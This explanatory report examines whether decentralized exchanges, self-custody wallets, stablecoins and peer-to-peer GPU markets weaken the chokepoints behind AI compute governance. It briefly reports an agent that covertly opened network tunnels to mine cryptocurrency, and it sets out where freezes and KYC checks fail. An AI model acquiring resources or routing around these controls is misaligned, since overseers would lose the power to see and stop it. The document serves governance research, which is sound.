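# Permissionless Finance, Peer-to-Peer GPU Markets and Control over Money and Compute

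## Exchanges and clouds as points of control

Permissionless finance lets anyone hold, trade and send money by following technical rules, with no operator to approve users. It runs on cryptocurrencies, digital coins whose users keep a shared record of who owns what. Peer-to-peer GPU markets apply a similar idea to computing, with many independent owners renting out the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Both compete with companies that know who their customers are. A regulated exchange trades crypto, and usually holds it for customers, under a licence that requires it to identify them. A major cloud rents out computing from its own very large data centers. Some proposals for controlling dangerous AI rely on these companies being able to refuse customers, which is less effective if those customers can go elsewhere.

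### Money and computing in outline

A blockchain is a ledger with identical copies on many computers. Once enough of those computers accept a transaction, nobody can erase it. Coins on the ledger belong to an address, a string of characters with no name attached, and whoever knows the address's secret key can move its coins. A wallet is the software or device that stores keys. In self-custody the owner keeps the keys, while in an ordinary exchange account the exchange keeps them and owes the customer the coins, much as a bank owes a depositor money. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep the same value as a currency. It is usually issued by a company that can freeze it, such as Tether for USDT and Circle for USDC.

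Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks and exchanges to verify a customer's identity before serving them. The rules have the most effect at off-ramps, the services that convert crypto into bank money.

AI computing runs largely on chips called GPUs (graphics processing units). Analysts measure a stock of GPUs in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so a run of that size would occupy about 800 H100s for a year, or 10,000 for a month.

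Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by processing enormous amounts of data. Running the model applies the finished weights to a request. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, but running one copy of the finished model takes far fewer.

### Three powers

A chokepoint is a party or place that many transactions must pass through and that can see them, refuse them, and stop or reverse them later. Leverage is what a state or company can make others do, or stop them doing, because it controls a chokepoint. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) divides these powers slightly differently. States with authority over the hubs of a global network can gather information from what flows through them (the "panopticon effect") and cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"), though a state can have the first power without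 the second.

Binance, the largest crypto exchange, has more than 335 million registered users and held about $160 billion of assets at the time of its 2024 annual report, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Binance’s possible hack triggers US$3 billion freeze in crypto assets* (2026). It can match the sending address on the ledger with its records of which customer received the coins. When ICIJ, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, asked about money flowing in from Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that the US government had flagged as a laundering risk, Binance replied that its compliance department investigates users who deal with Huione.

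The best recent example of refusal and stopping is the theft of October 29, 2026, when hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance's own wallets. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) describes how Coinbase, an American exchange, then blocked transactions involving the compromised wallets. Binance meanwhile halted withdrawals, and a day later customers still could not take out some coins. Traders who had borrowed to invest could not add collateral, so they lost their positions. None of those customers had done anything wrong, which gives some idea of how completely an exchange controls deposited coins.

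Binance told ICIJ, however, that the technology does not let it block deposits. Anyone can send coins to any address, so an exchange can refuse coins only after they arrive, by declining to credit them or pay them out.

One case from 2025 shows the same powers in a major cloud. After the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli military stored recordings of intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the company reviewed how a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense was using it. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had examined its own business records without opening the customer's files. The records supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith wrote that the company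 decides what to offer its customers. Microsoft then disabled the subscriptions involved.

Reversal is the weakest of the three powers in both industries. A bank can often reverse a mistaken payment, but an exchange can correct only its own books and cannot recall coins sent to an outside wallet. Similarly, a cloud can end a job but cannot recall a trained model that the customer has copied elsewhere.

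### Four properties that come apart

The words permissionless, non-custodial, anonymous and decentralized describe different properties of the alternatives to these companies, though people often use them interchangeably. A service is permissionless if nobody has to approve its users, non-custodial if no one else holds the user's asset, anonymous if no identity attaches to the user, and decentralized if it has no single owner. Real systems mix these properties, but roughly, permissionless access weakens the power to refuse, anonymity weakens the power to see, and non-custody and decentralization weaken the power to stop.

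Anyone can use Bitcoin without permission, but it is not anonymous. Every transfer is public, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) points out that investigators can often identify the owner of an address when that person exchanges coins for ordinary money.

USDT in a self-held wallet is non-custodial but not decentralized, because Tether can freeze it. The Binance hackers held the keys to their stolen USDT, but Tether still froze 971.1 million of it 37 minutes after the main sweep. Issuers and others had frozen about $2.7 billion across all tokens, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance*. The hackers kept roughly $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

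A permissionless network can contain a party able to undo a transfer, even of ether. Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum (the blockchain whose coin is ether), is open to anyone, but it has a Security Council with emergency powers. Novaknown reports that the council moved about $30 million of ether and Arbitrum's own token out of the hackers' wallet without their signature.

In computing, a network can be decentralized but still require permission to take part. *Ratio1* (2025) describes a network in which many independent owners supply the machines, but each must pass KYC, and the network can deactivate those who fall short. The paper compares these owners to franchisees. An exchange that barely checks identities may not know whose coins it holds, but it can still refuse to return them.

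### Why AI-safety writers care

Interest in these channels comes from the worries that people may misuse a capable AI system for fraud, cyberattacks or worse, and that a system may escape its developers' control and pursue its own goals. In either case, expanding beyond the first few machines requires money and hardware. Marino and Juels observe that money helps with nearly any goal, so an AI system might seek it even when its final aim is harmless. They cite Alibaba researchers who found that an agent under development had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Evaluators who test whether a model could copy itself and spread now also check whether it can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

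Ordinary money generally has to pass through a bank, which can monitor a payment, stop it or freeze the account. Marino and Juels call this a chokepoint. They argue that crypto lacks chokepoints by design, except where coins enter or leave the conventional economy, where companies hold customers' keys, and where stablecoin issuers have built in controls.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for hardware as a point of control. It examines which ingredient of AI a government could realistically control. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so once somebody publishes them, copies spread at almost no cost. Computing power ("compute") differs in four respects.

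- It is detectable. Large-scale training needs thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw a great deal of electricity. One estimate they cite put the number of data centers of the largest class, those above about 100 megawatts, at only around 140 in 2023.
- It is excludable. To use a chip, someone must possess it or rent it from whoever does, and the possessor can cut the connection. Two users also cannot use the same computing power at the same moment.
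- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory, which is more than anyone can do for the talent of an engineer.
- Few suppliers make it. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips. It depends on lithography machines that only one firm, ASML, builds. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of data-center GPU design, and a few large companies dominated cloud computing.

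The paper concludes from these properties that compute could help a government learn who is building advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce rules on those who do.

A peer-to-peer market weakens some of the four properties but not all of them. It spreads chips among many small providers, which makes a large user harder to spot and leaves no single provider able to exclude them. But a handful of firms still make the chips. The case for controlling compute was also always strongest for training. Sastry and colleagues concede that individual copies of a model can run on so little hardware that finding them is extremely difficult, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls.

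### The erosion argument

The claim that permissionless channels undermine this kind of control is best set out in steps, because each rests on different evidence.

1. Regulated exchanges and major clouds now hold real leverage.
2. Other channels provide the same services without any party that can refuse a user.
3. Those channels are large enough to matter.
4. The whole path from money to running hardware can avoid every gatekeeper.

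Supporters of open computing present the second premise as an advantage. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) objects to a few large providers setting the prices, quotas and terms for everyone else's access to AI, and proposes pooling idle workstations and gaming PCs instead. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), which treats the same development as a governance problem, describes training networks with "no central choke point", where new machines join without a central authority's approval and other participants check their work using cryptographic proofs.

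The scale required depends on the task. Training a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold takes hundreds or thousands of H100-equivalents for months, while running one stolen copy may need only a few chips. The third premise could therefore easily be false for someone training a model and true for someone running a stolen one. Similarly, a financial market that could never absorb a billion dollars unnoticed may easily handle a month's rent on a server.

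The fourth premise is the hardest to meet, because a single gatekeeper anywhere along the path may be enough to make it fail. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) similarly notes that a second chip designer adds little supply security if both designers depend on the same foundry. In the GPU market, a buyer who avoids every exchange gains little if the GPU owner accepts only bank transfers from named customers. However, the remaining gatekeeper still has to recognise what it sees, and a bank that sees a payment to a hosting company may not know what the machine is for.

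Whether governments should regulate the channels is a separate question. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes extending KYC from banks to large compute providers, so that access to powerful hardware would be "traceable, auditable, and revocable". Someone could accept all four premises and still reject such rules for decentralized markets, believing that they would fail or would reduce privacy and concentrate power too much. It is also possible to doubt the third premise and still want rules in place before the channels grow.

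### Testing the first premise

If exchanges and clouds have little leverage to begin with, other channels can't erode much of it. Exchanges and clouds do have real powers, as the Binance and Microsoft cases show, but whether these give them leverage over dangerous AI depends on whether they look for it, whether the law requires them to act, and whether other countries cooperate.

Microsoft opened its review of the Israeli unit's conduct only after the *Guardian* published its report, and Smith thanked the newspaper for drawing on sources with information that Microsoft could not reach under its privacy commitments to customers. Binance gave ICIJ no details on whether it had frozen funds or closed accounts over the Huione money. Cloud providers could monitor customers' use more closely than they do. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing records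 and basic technical data would probably let a provider tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and estimate the compute consumed, without reading the customer's code. But a provider sees only its own machines, and Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one cloud can split the work among several.

The law regulates computing less than money. Banks and exchanges have long had KYC duties. The main American attempt to regulate clouds was Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which introduced reporting on very large training runs and computing clusters, and identity checks on foreign customers. A later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Even in finance, the state sometimes requests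 cooperation instead of requiring it. After the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) encouraged private firms to help.

Farrell and Newman's two case studies show how much control depends on law and diplomacy. In financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could both gather information and cut countries off, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could gather information on its own, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering companies to cut another country off. Heim and colleagues expect the same dependence in computing. They say the success of cloud oversight "hinges on its multilateral adoption", since AI work could otherwise move to countries with looser oversight.

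Using leverage can also weaken it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a June 2026 directive on frontier AI as a chokepoint closing, and reports a scramble for alternative suppliers afterwards. How quickly customers can leave depends on switching costs and how long new capacity takes to build. Ordinary crypto customers do not seem to be rushing to leave. Once Binance restored services after the largest theft in crypto's history, they withdrew a net $4.72 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026), or about 3 per cent of the custody figure in Binance's 2024 report. This is weak evidence about people with a strong reason to avoid exchanges, who will accept worse prices and more inconvenience than the average customer.

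## Decentralized exchanges and how much they can trade

A decentralized exchange is a program on a blockchain that lets people swap tokens from their own wallets. It opens no accounts, so nobody asks users for their names. Trading is therefore a fairly clean test of two premises of the erosion argument: that other channels offer the same service without anyone being able to refuse users, and that these channels are large enough to matter.

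### How a pool sets a price

An ordinary exchange matches people who want to buy with people who want to sell. Most decentralized exchanges have users trade against a pool instead, a stock of two tokens that other users have deposited in return for a share of the trading fees. The program that holds the pool and quotes the price is an automated market maker. The classic version, which the exchange Uniswap popularised, follows the constant-product rule:

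x · y = k

Here x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool, and k is a number that trades must keep constant, ignoring fees.

Suppose a pool holds 10 million dollars in stablecoins and 5,000 ether (ETH). The price is the ratio of the two, 2,000 dollars per ETH, and k is 50 billion. Someone now spends 10,000 dollars on ETH.

1. The buyer's money goes into the pool, which then holds 10,010,000 dollars.
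2. To keep k at 50 billion, the pool must hold 50 billion ÷ 10,010,000, or 4,995.005 ETH.
3. The program pays out the difference, 4.995 ETH.

At the starting price the buyer would have received 5 ETH, so the shortfall is about 0.1 per cent. On a 1-million-dollar purchase, the buyer gets 454.55 ETH instead of the 500 implied by the starting price, a shortfall of 9.1 per cent. The purchase leaves the pool with 11 million dollars and 4,545.45 ETH, and raises its quoted price to 2,420 dollars.

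In general, a purchase of size d buys less ether than the starting price implies, by a fraction d ÷ (x + d), so the shortfall depends on the size of the trade relative to the pool. Spending 10 million dollars in this pool would buy only half the ether implied by that price. The program accepts purchases of any size, but the average price rises with the amount spent.

The missing 9 per cent goes to other traders. If ether still costs 2,000 dollars elsewhere, someone can buy 454.55 ETH there for about 909,000 dollars, sell it to the pool for 1 million and keep the difference. That trade also returns the pool to where it started. A hundred purchases of 10,000 dollars made back to back would get the same 454.55 ETH in total as one large purchase. If the purchases were spaced far enough apart for others to correct the price, each would lose only 0.1 per cent, plus a fee that is often 0.3 per cent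 or less. A pool's capacity is therefore better described as a rate, in dollars per hour at a given cost, than as a fixed sum.

### Getting more out of the same deposits

Most of the money in a plain pool sits idle because the rule keeps some back for every possible price. Uniswap's third version, from 2021, introduced concentrated liquidity, which lets depositors choose a price range for their money. If everyone in the example pool chose the range from 1,800 to about 2,222 dollars, the same deposits would behave, inside that range, like a plain pool almost 20 times as large. The 1-million-dollar purchase would then fall short by about 0.5 per cent instead of 9. But unlike a plain pool, this one can run out. A purchase of roughly 10.5 million dollars would take all 5,000 ETH, leaving nothing to sell above 2,222 dollars.

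Aggregators are programs that search many pools and split an order among them. Splitting a 1-million-dollar purchase between two plain pools like the one above would cut the shortfall from 9.1 to 4.8 per cent, and splitting it among ten would cut it to about 1 per cent.

Some newer exchanges have gone back to the order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The largest, Hyperliquid, keeps its book on its own blockchain. The validators, which are the computers that check and order the blockchain's transactions, also match buyers with sellers. Hyperliquid deals mainly in perpetual futures, or "perps", which are contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader deposits collateral and takes a position that may be many times larger. Perps are useful for betting on a price or insuring against changes in it, but they don't deliver the coin, so they do little for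 someone who needs bitcoin to pay a supplier.

### What the volume figures count

In September 2026 decentralized exchanges (DEXs) handled $279 billion of spot trades, which are immediate swaps of one asset for another. Centralized exchanges (CEXs), which are run by companies, handled $1.13 trillion. EconoTimes' *DEXs Accounted for 19.8% of Combined CEX and DEX Spot Volume* distinguishes two percentages that people often confuse. Decentralized exchanges had 19.8 per cent of the combined volume, but their volume equalled about 25 per cent of the centralized figure. Most headlines about records use the second percentage, which sounds more impressive.

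The long series uses that second measure. It comes from Lim's *DEX to CEX Volume Ratios Reach New Highs in 2025*, a study for the data company CoinGecko that compared the ten largest exchanges of each kind month by month. The ratio was 6.0 per cent in January 2021, rose to 14.6 per cent a year later and fell to 5.4 per cent in September 2022. It barely changed in November 2022, when FTX, a large centralized exchange, collapsed while holding its customers' money, even though the collapse gave people a strong reason to trade from their own wallets. The lasting rise came in 2025, starting with a craze for memecoins (tokens people trade as a joke or a gamble), after which the ratio stayed at around 20 per cent for several months.

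June 2025 is an outlier and the highest month on record, at 37.4 per cent. Lim attributes most of the jump to PancakeSwap, a decentralized exchange that was filling orders routed from Binance Alpha, a platform belonging to Binance, the largest centralized exchange.

A different series, in The Block's *DEXs capture record 24% of spot crypto trading as CEX volumes sink* (2026), put the ratio of decentralized to centralized spot volume at 24 per cent in July 2026, up from 17 per cent a year before. (The headline wrongly calls this a share of spot trading.) The Defiant's *DEX Spot Volume Hit a Record 24% of CEX Volume in July* reports that overall volumes were at a two-year low that month, so part of the record came from a fall in centralized volume. September is better evidence of growth, since both kinds of exchange traded more than in August.

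Perps have grown faster from a lower base. By Lim's figures, decentralized perp volume rose from 2.1 per cent of the centralized total in January 2023 to 11.7 per cent in November 2025. The Block's figure for the same month, as reported by CryptoRank, was 18.4 per cent. Both sources are reputable, and their figures differ at least partly because they include different exchanges, which is a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

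The 2026 figures come from two later CoinGecko publications. *CEX & DEX Trading Activity Report 2026* (2026) covers January, and *2026 Q2 Crypto Industry Report* (2026) covers the second quarter. Both percentages in the table are calculated from the dollar amounts, which give 21 per cent for second-quarter spot trading, although CoinGecko prints 23.5. Open interest is the value of perp positions that traders hold at a given moment.

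| Measure | Decentralized | Centralized | Share of both combined | Ratio to centralized | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, January 2026 | $231bn | $1.47tn | 13.6% | 15.7% | CoinGecko |
| Spot, April to June 2026 | $409bn | $1.95tn | 17.3% | 21.0% | CoinGecko |
| Spot, September 2026 | $279bn | $1.13tn | 19.8% | 24.7% | EconoTimes |
| Perps, January 2026 | $739bn | $6.50tn | 10.2% | 11.4% | CoinGecko |
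| Perps, April to June 2026 | $1.7tn | $12.7tn | 11.8% | 13.4% | CoinGecko |
| Perp open interest, 1 July 2026 | $14.0bn | $71.0bn | 16.5% | 19.7% | CoinGecko |

Not all trading in the centralized column is strictly supervised. CoinGecko records that in mid-2026 Singapore's financial regulator put both Hyperliquid and Bybit, the second-largest centralized spot exchange that quarter, on its investor alert list.

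Decentralized trading has slowed since September. Volume was about $213 billion in the 30 days to 31 October, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes' *Decentralized-Exchange Volume Rises 18.59% to $52.42 Billion* reports that volume rose to $52.42 billion in one week of November 2026, with $14.58 billion of it on Uniswap. The week's total was still well below September's weekly average of about $65 billion.

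### Why volume overstates usable depth

Someone who wants to move a large sum cares about depth, which is how much a market can absorb before the price changes by, say, 1 per cent. Trading volume is a poor guide to depth.

Daily trading volume on a network can exceed the total assets deposited there, because the same money can trade many times. On one Friday in August 2026, decentralized exchanges on Robinhood Chain, a new network built by the American broker Robinhood, handled $989 million of trades. According to The Block's *Robinhood Chain hits record $989 million in daily DEX volume* (2026), all the assets deposited in programs on that network came to $708 million at the time, and only part of those would have been in trading pools.

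Wash trading also inflates volume. A trader who controls two wallets can sell a token back and forth to make it look popular, and if the same person also supplied the pool, they get most of the fees back. Anyone can create another wallet, so outsiders have trouble telling whether fifty wallets belong to fifty traders or one. Centralized exchanges also have reasons to exaggerate volume, and outsiders can't inspect their trades, so it is unclear whether fake trading raises or lowers the ratio of decentralized to centralized volume.

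Rewards produce trades that are real but would not otherwise happen. Several perp exchanges have promised free tokens to active users, and CryptoRank names these programs as one of two main causes of the growth in late 2025. CoinGecko partly attributes Hyperliquid's larger market share in the second quarter of 2026 to the end of rivals' giveaways. Still, the open-interest figures suggest that rewards don't explain all of the trading. Decentralized exchanges had a larger share of positions held than of volume traded, the opposite of what one would expect if their users were mostly trading back and forth to earn rewards.

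CoinGecko counted 24 million new tokens between January 2025 and January 2026. Uniswap listed 57 per cent of them, while the centralized exchange that listed the most took on about 0.01 per cent. Palmer (2026), in *Robinhood Chain reached $10B in cumulative DEX volume in 22 days*, estimates that memecoins made up more than 80 per cent of the chain's early volume. Many such tokens have almost no liquidity relative to their market value. One called Artificial Inu reached a market value of $135 million on 30 August 2026, when its main pool, which paired it with a token tracking Nvidia's shares, held about $3.3 million. If that was a plain pool with half its value on each side, all the holders selling at once could have taken out at most about $1.65 million in tokenized Nvidia shares, or 1.2 per cent of the market value.

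The relevant part of the $279 billion is therefore swaps among bitcoin, ether, a few other large coins and the main stablecoins. These pairs also have the deepest pools, so excluding memecoins reduces the headline figure much more than it reduces usable capacity. Depth also shifts between networks. CoinMarketCap's *Ethereum Price Stalls as DEX Trading Share Falls to Lowest Since 2018* reports that Ethereum's main network handled 13.6 per cent of decentralized trading in September 2026, its lowest monthly share since 2018. In the November week that EconoTimes covered, it ranked first again with about 24 per cent.

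### Who can still refuse a trade

Most users reach the pools through a website, usually one run by a company. Uniswap Labs, which runs Uniswap's main site, screens wallets for links to sanctions and has removed some tokens from its listings. The pools themselves apply no such checks, so users can avoid these restrictions by trading another way, but the company's site is by far the most convenient route. Trading through other routes is also concentrated. On 2 September 2026, a single trading terminal, GMGN, handled $479.7 million of the $1.03 billion traded through all such terminals, according to The Defiant's *Trading Terminals Post First $1 Billion Day Since January 2025*.

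The user's wallet then normally sends the transaction to a server that forwards it to the network. A company often runs that server too, and can refuse to forward the transaction. Whoever assembles the next block then chooses which transactions to include. On Ethereum, being left out of a block mostly causes delay, because a different validator proposes each block. If four out of five validators left a transaction out, it would wait five blocks on average, or about a minute. To keep it out permanently, other validators would also have to reject any block that contained it.

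Smaller and newer networks give their operators more control. Robinhood Chain uses Arbitrum's technology, and networks of that type generally depend on one operator to order transactions. The Defiant's *Robinhood Chain DEX Volume Hits $1.49 Billion* ranked it second among all networks by daily volume around the start of September 2026. A growing part of the permissionless market therefore runs on infrastructure built by a regulated American company that has a lot to lose by ignoring a court order.

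Finally, the exchange program may have an administrator. Nobody can alter or pause Uniswap's core pool programs, including the people who wrote them. Many other exchange programs have an administrator key that can pause trading or replace the code, usually for emergencies. The networks that exchanges run on can have administrators too. Arbitrum's emergency council took back part of the stolen Binance funds in October 2026. It had already frozen about $70 million in April after another theft, as Value the Markets' *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million After Hack by Lazarus Group* reports. If a pool includes a stablecoin, the stablecoin's issuer can also freeze tokens, whatever the exchange does.

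### Three hard cases from 2025

The claim that "no one can refuse" is easy to make while nothing is going wrong. Three emergencies in 2025 tested it.

In March 2025 a trader on Hyperliquid held a large bet that JELLY, a small memecoin, would fall. The bet ended up with the exchange's market-making fund, which is financed by ordinary users and takes over bets that run out of collateral. The trader then bought JELLY heavily on other exchanges, where it took little money to push the price up. The fund's paper loss reached $13.5 million, according to a CoinDesk report carried by CryptoNewz (2025).

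Hyperliquid's validators voted to close the market and settled every position at $0.0095, the price at which one of the trader's accounts had opened its bet. Outside exchanges were reporting about $0.50. FXStreet (2025) reports that the fund made a profit of $703,000. Hyperliquid promised to make up users' losses, except for "flagged addresses", and The Defiant reports that it later used a better price, $0.037555, to refund people who had bet on a rise. Within a day, the operators of a decentralized exchange had stopped a market, overridden its price and refused compensation to particular users. A regulated exchange could hardly have intervened more, and might have faced more scrutiny for it.

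Afterwards, Hyperliquid moved such votes onto the blockchain, where anyone can see them. The announcement, which CryptoRank (2025) quotes, mentions five validators that belong to Hyperliquid's own foundation. People were still complaining that there were too few validators when Fortune (2026) profiled the exchange, though the magazine judged that it mostly lives up to its claims of decentralization.

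The second emergency came in May, when a thief drained about $223 million from Cetus, a decentralized exchange on the Sui blockchain. Cetus paused its program. Sui's validators then changed a configuration file to make their machines reject transactions from the thief's wallets. They did this without a vote, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test*. A transaction on Sui needs signatures from validators holding more than two thirds of the stake (the coins that validators and their backers have put up), so validators with just over a third can block it. The freeze caught about $162 million, but the other $61 million or so had already gone.

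Validators with 90.9 per cent of the stake later voted to move the frozen money to a wallet under joint control, according to Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025). The thief still had the secret keys but could no longer use them to move the coins. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* compares this with Ethereum's response to the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund. Ethereum's users rewrote their ledger to undo that theft, but a minority objected and kept the old version going as a separate currency. Sui's validators seem to have met far less resistance.

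THORChain, by contrast, kept processing swaps for the thieves who robbed Bybit in February 2025, even after the FBI asked services of this type to block their addresses. It swaps coins that live on different blockchains, such as ether for bitcoin, which makes it valuable to anyone holding a lot of ether that companies are watching. By early March, about $900 million of the stolen ether had gone through it, according to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou. Some of THORChain's operators voted to halt ether trading, but others quickly reversed the halt.

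THORChain's operators could have intervened against the thieves but chose not to. A month earlier, they had suspended withdrawals from the network's own lending and savings products when it could not pay its debts. They may have let the thieves' swaps continue because Bybit's losses cost THORChain nothing, while the swaps earned it fees. By contrast, the JELLY trade threatened a fund that Hyperliquid's own users had paid for, and the Cetus theft hit one of the main exchanges on Sui. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that validators intervene mostly to protect their own network. If so, an outside government seeking their help would have to rely on pressure or law, both of which work better on operators it can identify.

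### Do the two premises hold for trading?

Hyperliquid, Sui and any exchange with an administrator key have parties that can refuse a user, so the premise that no one can is false in general. It is nearly true for swaps of major coins through an unalterable pool on a large network, where even a determined website operator or a handful of validators can only inconvenience the user. Where validators can refuse users, they act only against addresses that have already caused visible trouble, and no one checks new users beforehand as a regulated exchange does. This is a serious gap for AI governance, because a buyer of computing power would probably look like any other customer until well after the purchase.

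Decentralized exchanges swap crypto for crypto and cannot pay out bank money. They also leave trading largely open to surveillance, since every swap on an ordinary blockchain is public.

Decentralized exchanges could handle the payments for a large training run even if most of their reported volume is discounted. Renting 10,000 H100s for a month, enough for a training run at the European Union's threshold, would cost $18 million at $2.50 per chip per hour, or $25,000 an hour in total. The plain pool in the example above could convert that amount each hour at a shortfall of 0.25 per cent plus fees, provided other traders kept correcting its price. Decentralized exchanges handled over $9 billion of spot trades a day in September 2026. Even if nine tenths of that was memecoins, wash trading and repeat trades of the same dollars, a day's rent would be less than 0.1 per cent of the remainder.

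Billions of dollars are harder to trade. THORChain took days to move $900 million, in full view of investigators, and moving it faster would have been expensive. But renting computers for the runs that current thresholds describe does not cost billions, so trading capacity is unlikely to stop such a buyer. It is harder to obtain coins that no company can freeze or trace back to a person, and then to find someone with chips who will accept them.

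## Self-custody, stablecoins and the power to freeze

A buyer who can swap coins freely still has to hold and spend them. Whether anyone can stop a payment from the buyer's own wallet depends mostly on who has the secret key and whether the coin has an issuer.

### What holding the key changes

A secret key is a very large random number. Software calculates an address from it in a way that is practically impossible to reverse, so publishing the address doesn't reveal the key. To make a payment, the owner writes a short message stating the amount and recipient, and uses the key to compute a signature for that message. Any computer on the network can check that the signature matches the address without learning the key. If the signature matches and the address holds enough coins, the network adds the payment to the ledger.

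With self-custody, people hold the keys to their own tokens and can send them without an account at a bank or exchange. A customer of a bank or exchange has to ask the company to make a payment, so a court can stop the payment by ordering the company to refuse. To stop a self-custody payment, the court has to reach the holder, the token's issuer (if it has one) or the next recipient. Finding the holder may be the hardest part. Once police know who the holder is, they can seize the device that stores the key, and a judge can jail someone who refuses to hand over the key.

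The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, calls these wallets "unhosted". Its standards generally put duties on intermediaries instead of individuals, according to its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026). Most of these duties therefore don't apply to a payment between two unhosted wallets, though sanctions still do. Companies that only make wallet software or devices have no such duties either.

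The drawback of self-custody is that nobody can reset a lost key, and a thief who copies the key can do everything the owner can. Exchanges face the same problem on a larger scale. White (2026), in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*, explains that exchanges keep most of their customers' coins in "cold" wallets, whose keys stay offline, and a smaller part in internet-connected "hot" wallets that pay out withdrawals automatically. The thieves in October 2026 emptied hot wallets.

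### How much people hold themselves

No reliable figure exists for the share of coins in self-custody. In 2021 FATF tried to measure a related figure, the volume of payments that involve no regulated firm, but the analysis companies' data differed too much for it to give a definitive number. Its 2026 report still describes this volume as difficult to measure.

The ledger doesn't show who controls an address, and one exchange address can hold the coins of a million customers. Analysts have to guess which addresses belong to companies, and they tend to count an address as private if they can't identify it.

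FATF put stablecoins at $316 billion in October 2025, about 8 per cent of all crypto, which implies a total of nearly $4 trillion. A post that White reproduces put Binance's customer holdings at $144 billion a year later. Even if the market had halved in between, Binance, the largest exchange, would by this rough comparison have held only about 7 per cent of it. Other exchanges and investment funds hold a lot of the rest, and some belongs to people who have lost their keys, so not all of it is in self-custody.

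For control over money, the share held in self-custody matters less than how easily people can switch to it. An exchange customer can normally withdraw to a private wallet within minutes, so a small share would not stop a determined buyer from switching.

### Who can stop which coin

Bitcoin and ether are native coins, meaning the blockchain's own software tracks them and no company issued them. Only the network's validators (on Bitcoin, its miners) can block a transfer, and on large networks they can rarely do so for long.

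USDT and USDC are each entries in a program that the issuing company controls. The company takes in dollars, creates matching tokens, and invests the dollars in assets such as government bonds. It can freeze tokens even in self-custody, so it remains a chokepoint after they leave exchanges.

Other stablecoins, of which DAI is the best known, have no freeze that an issuer controls. FATF lists DAI as having no freeze function. Users lock up crypto worth more than the DAI they receive, and a program sells this collateral if its price falls too far. USDC has at times made up much of DAI's backing, and Circle could freeze that USDC. But this would hurt every DAI holder at once, so it is poorly suited to targeting one person.

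FATF says that 90 per cent of stablecoins were centralised in mid-2025, but doesn't specify whether this refers to their number or their value. It attributes about 3 per cent of stablecoin activity to crypto-backed coins. If their share of supply is similar, these coins are worth roughly $9.5 billion in total. That is more than 500 times the $18 million it would cost to rent 10,000 H100s for a month, so the supply is more than large enough for one buyer.

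### How a freeze works

A stablecoin's program is essentially a table of balances with rules for changing it. Suppose the owner of address A signs an order to send 500 tokens to address B. The network's computers then run the program, which goes through these steps:

1. Look for A on the issuer's list of blocked addresses, and reject the transfer if A is there.
2. Check that A has at least 500 tokens.
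3. Subtract 500 from A's balance and add 500 to B's.

To freeze A, the issuer uses its administrator key to sign a transaction that adds A to the list. The owner still has a working key and the tokens still show up at A, but no signature can move them. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Tether's list stops an address from sending USDT, while Circle's blocks USDC transactions at the address. Other coins in the same wallet remain usable.

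Freezing stablecoins is cheap. On the evening of the Binance theft, Whale Alert (2026), a service that tracks large transactions, logged a freeze of about 175 million USDT at a single address, for a network fee of 0.034 ether, or about $75. An issuer can also freeze several addresses at once. On 9 November, Tether froze five addresses holding a total of 24.35 million USDT in one Ethereum block (EconoTimes, *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT*, 2026).

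Many issuers can also destroy frozen tokens and create the same number at a new address. This lets them reverse a transfer, which exchanges cannot do once coins have left. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a law firm's guide, states that Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025 and has unblocked only 3.6 per cent of the addresses it has ever blocked. The low rate could mean that Tether makes few mistakes or that people it wrongly blocks have little chance of getting the mistake corrected. Daodu warns that someone who unknowingly accepts stolen tokens in a private trade can have their own wallet frozen.

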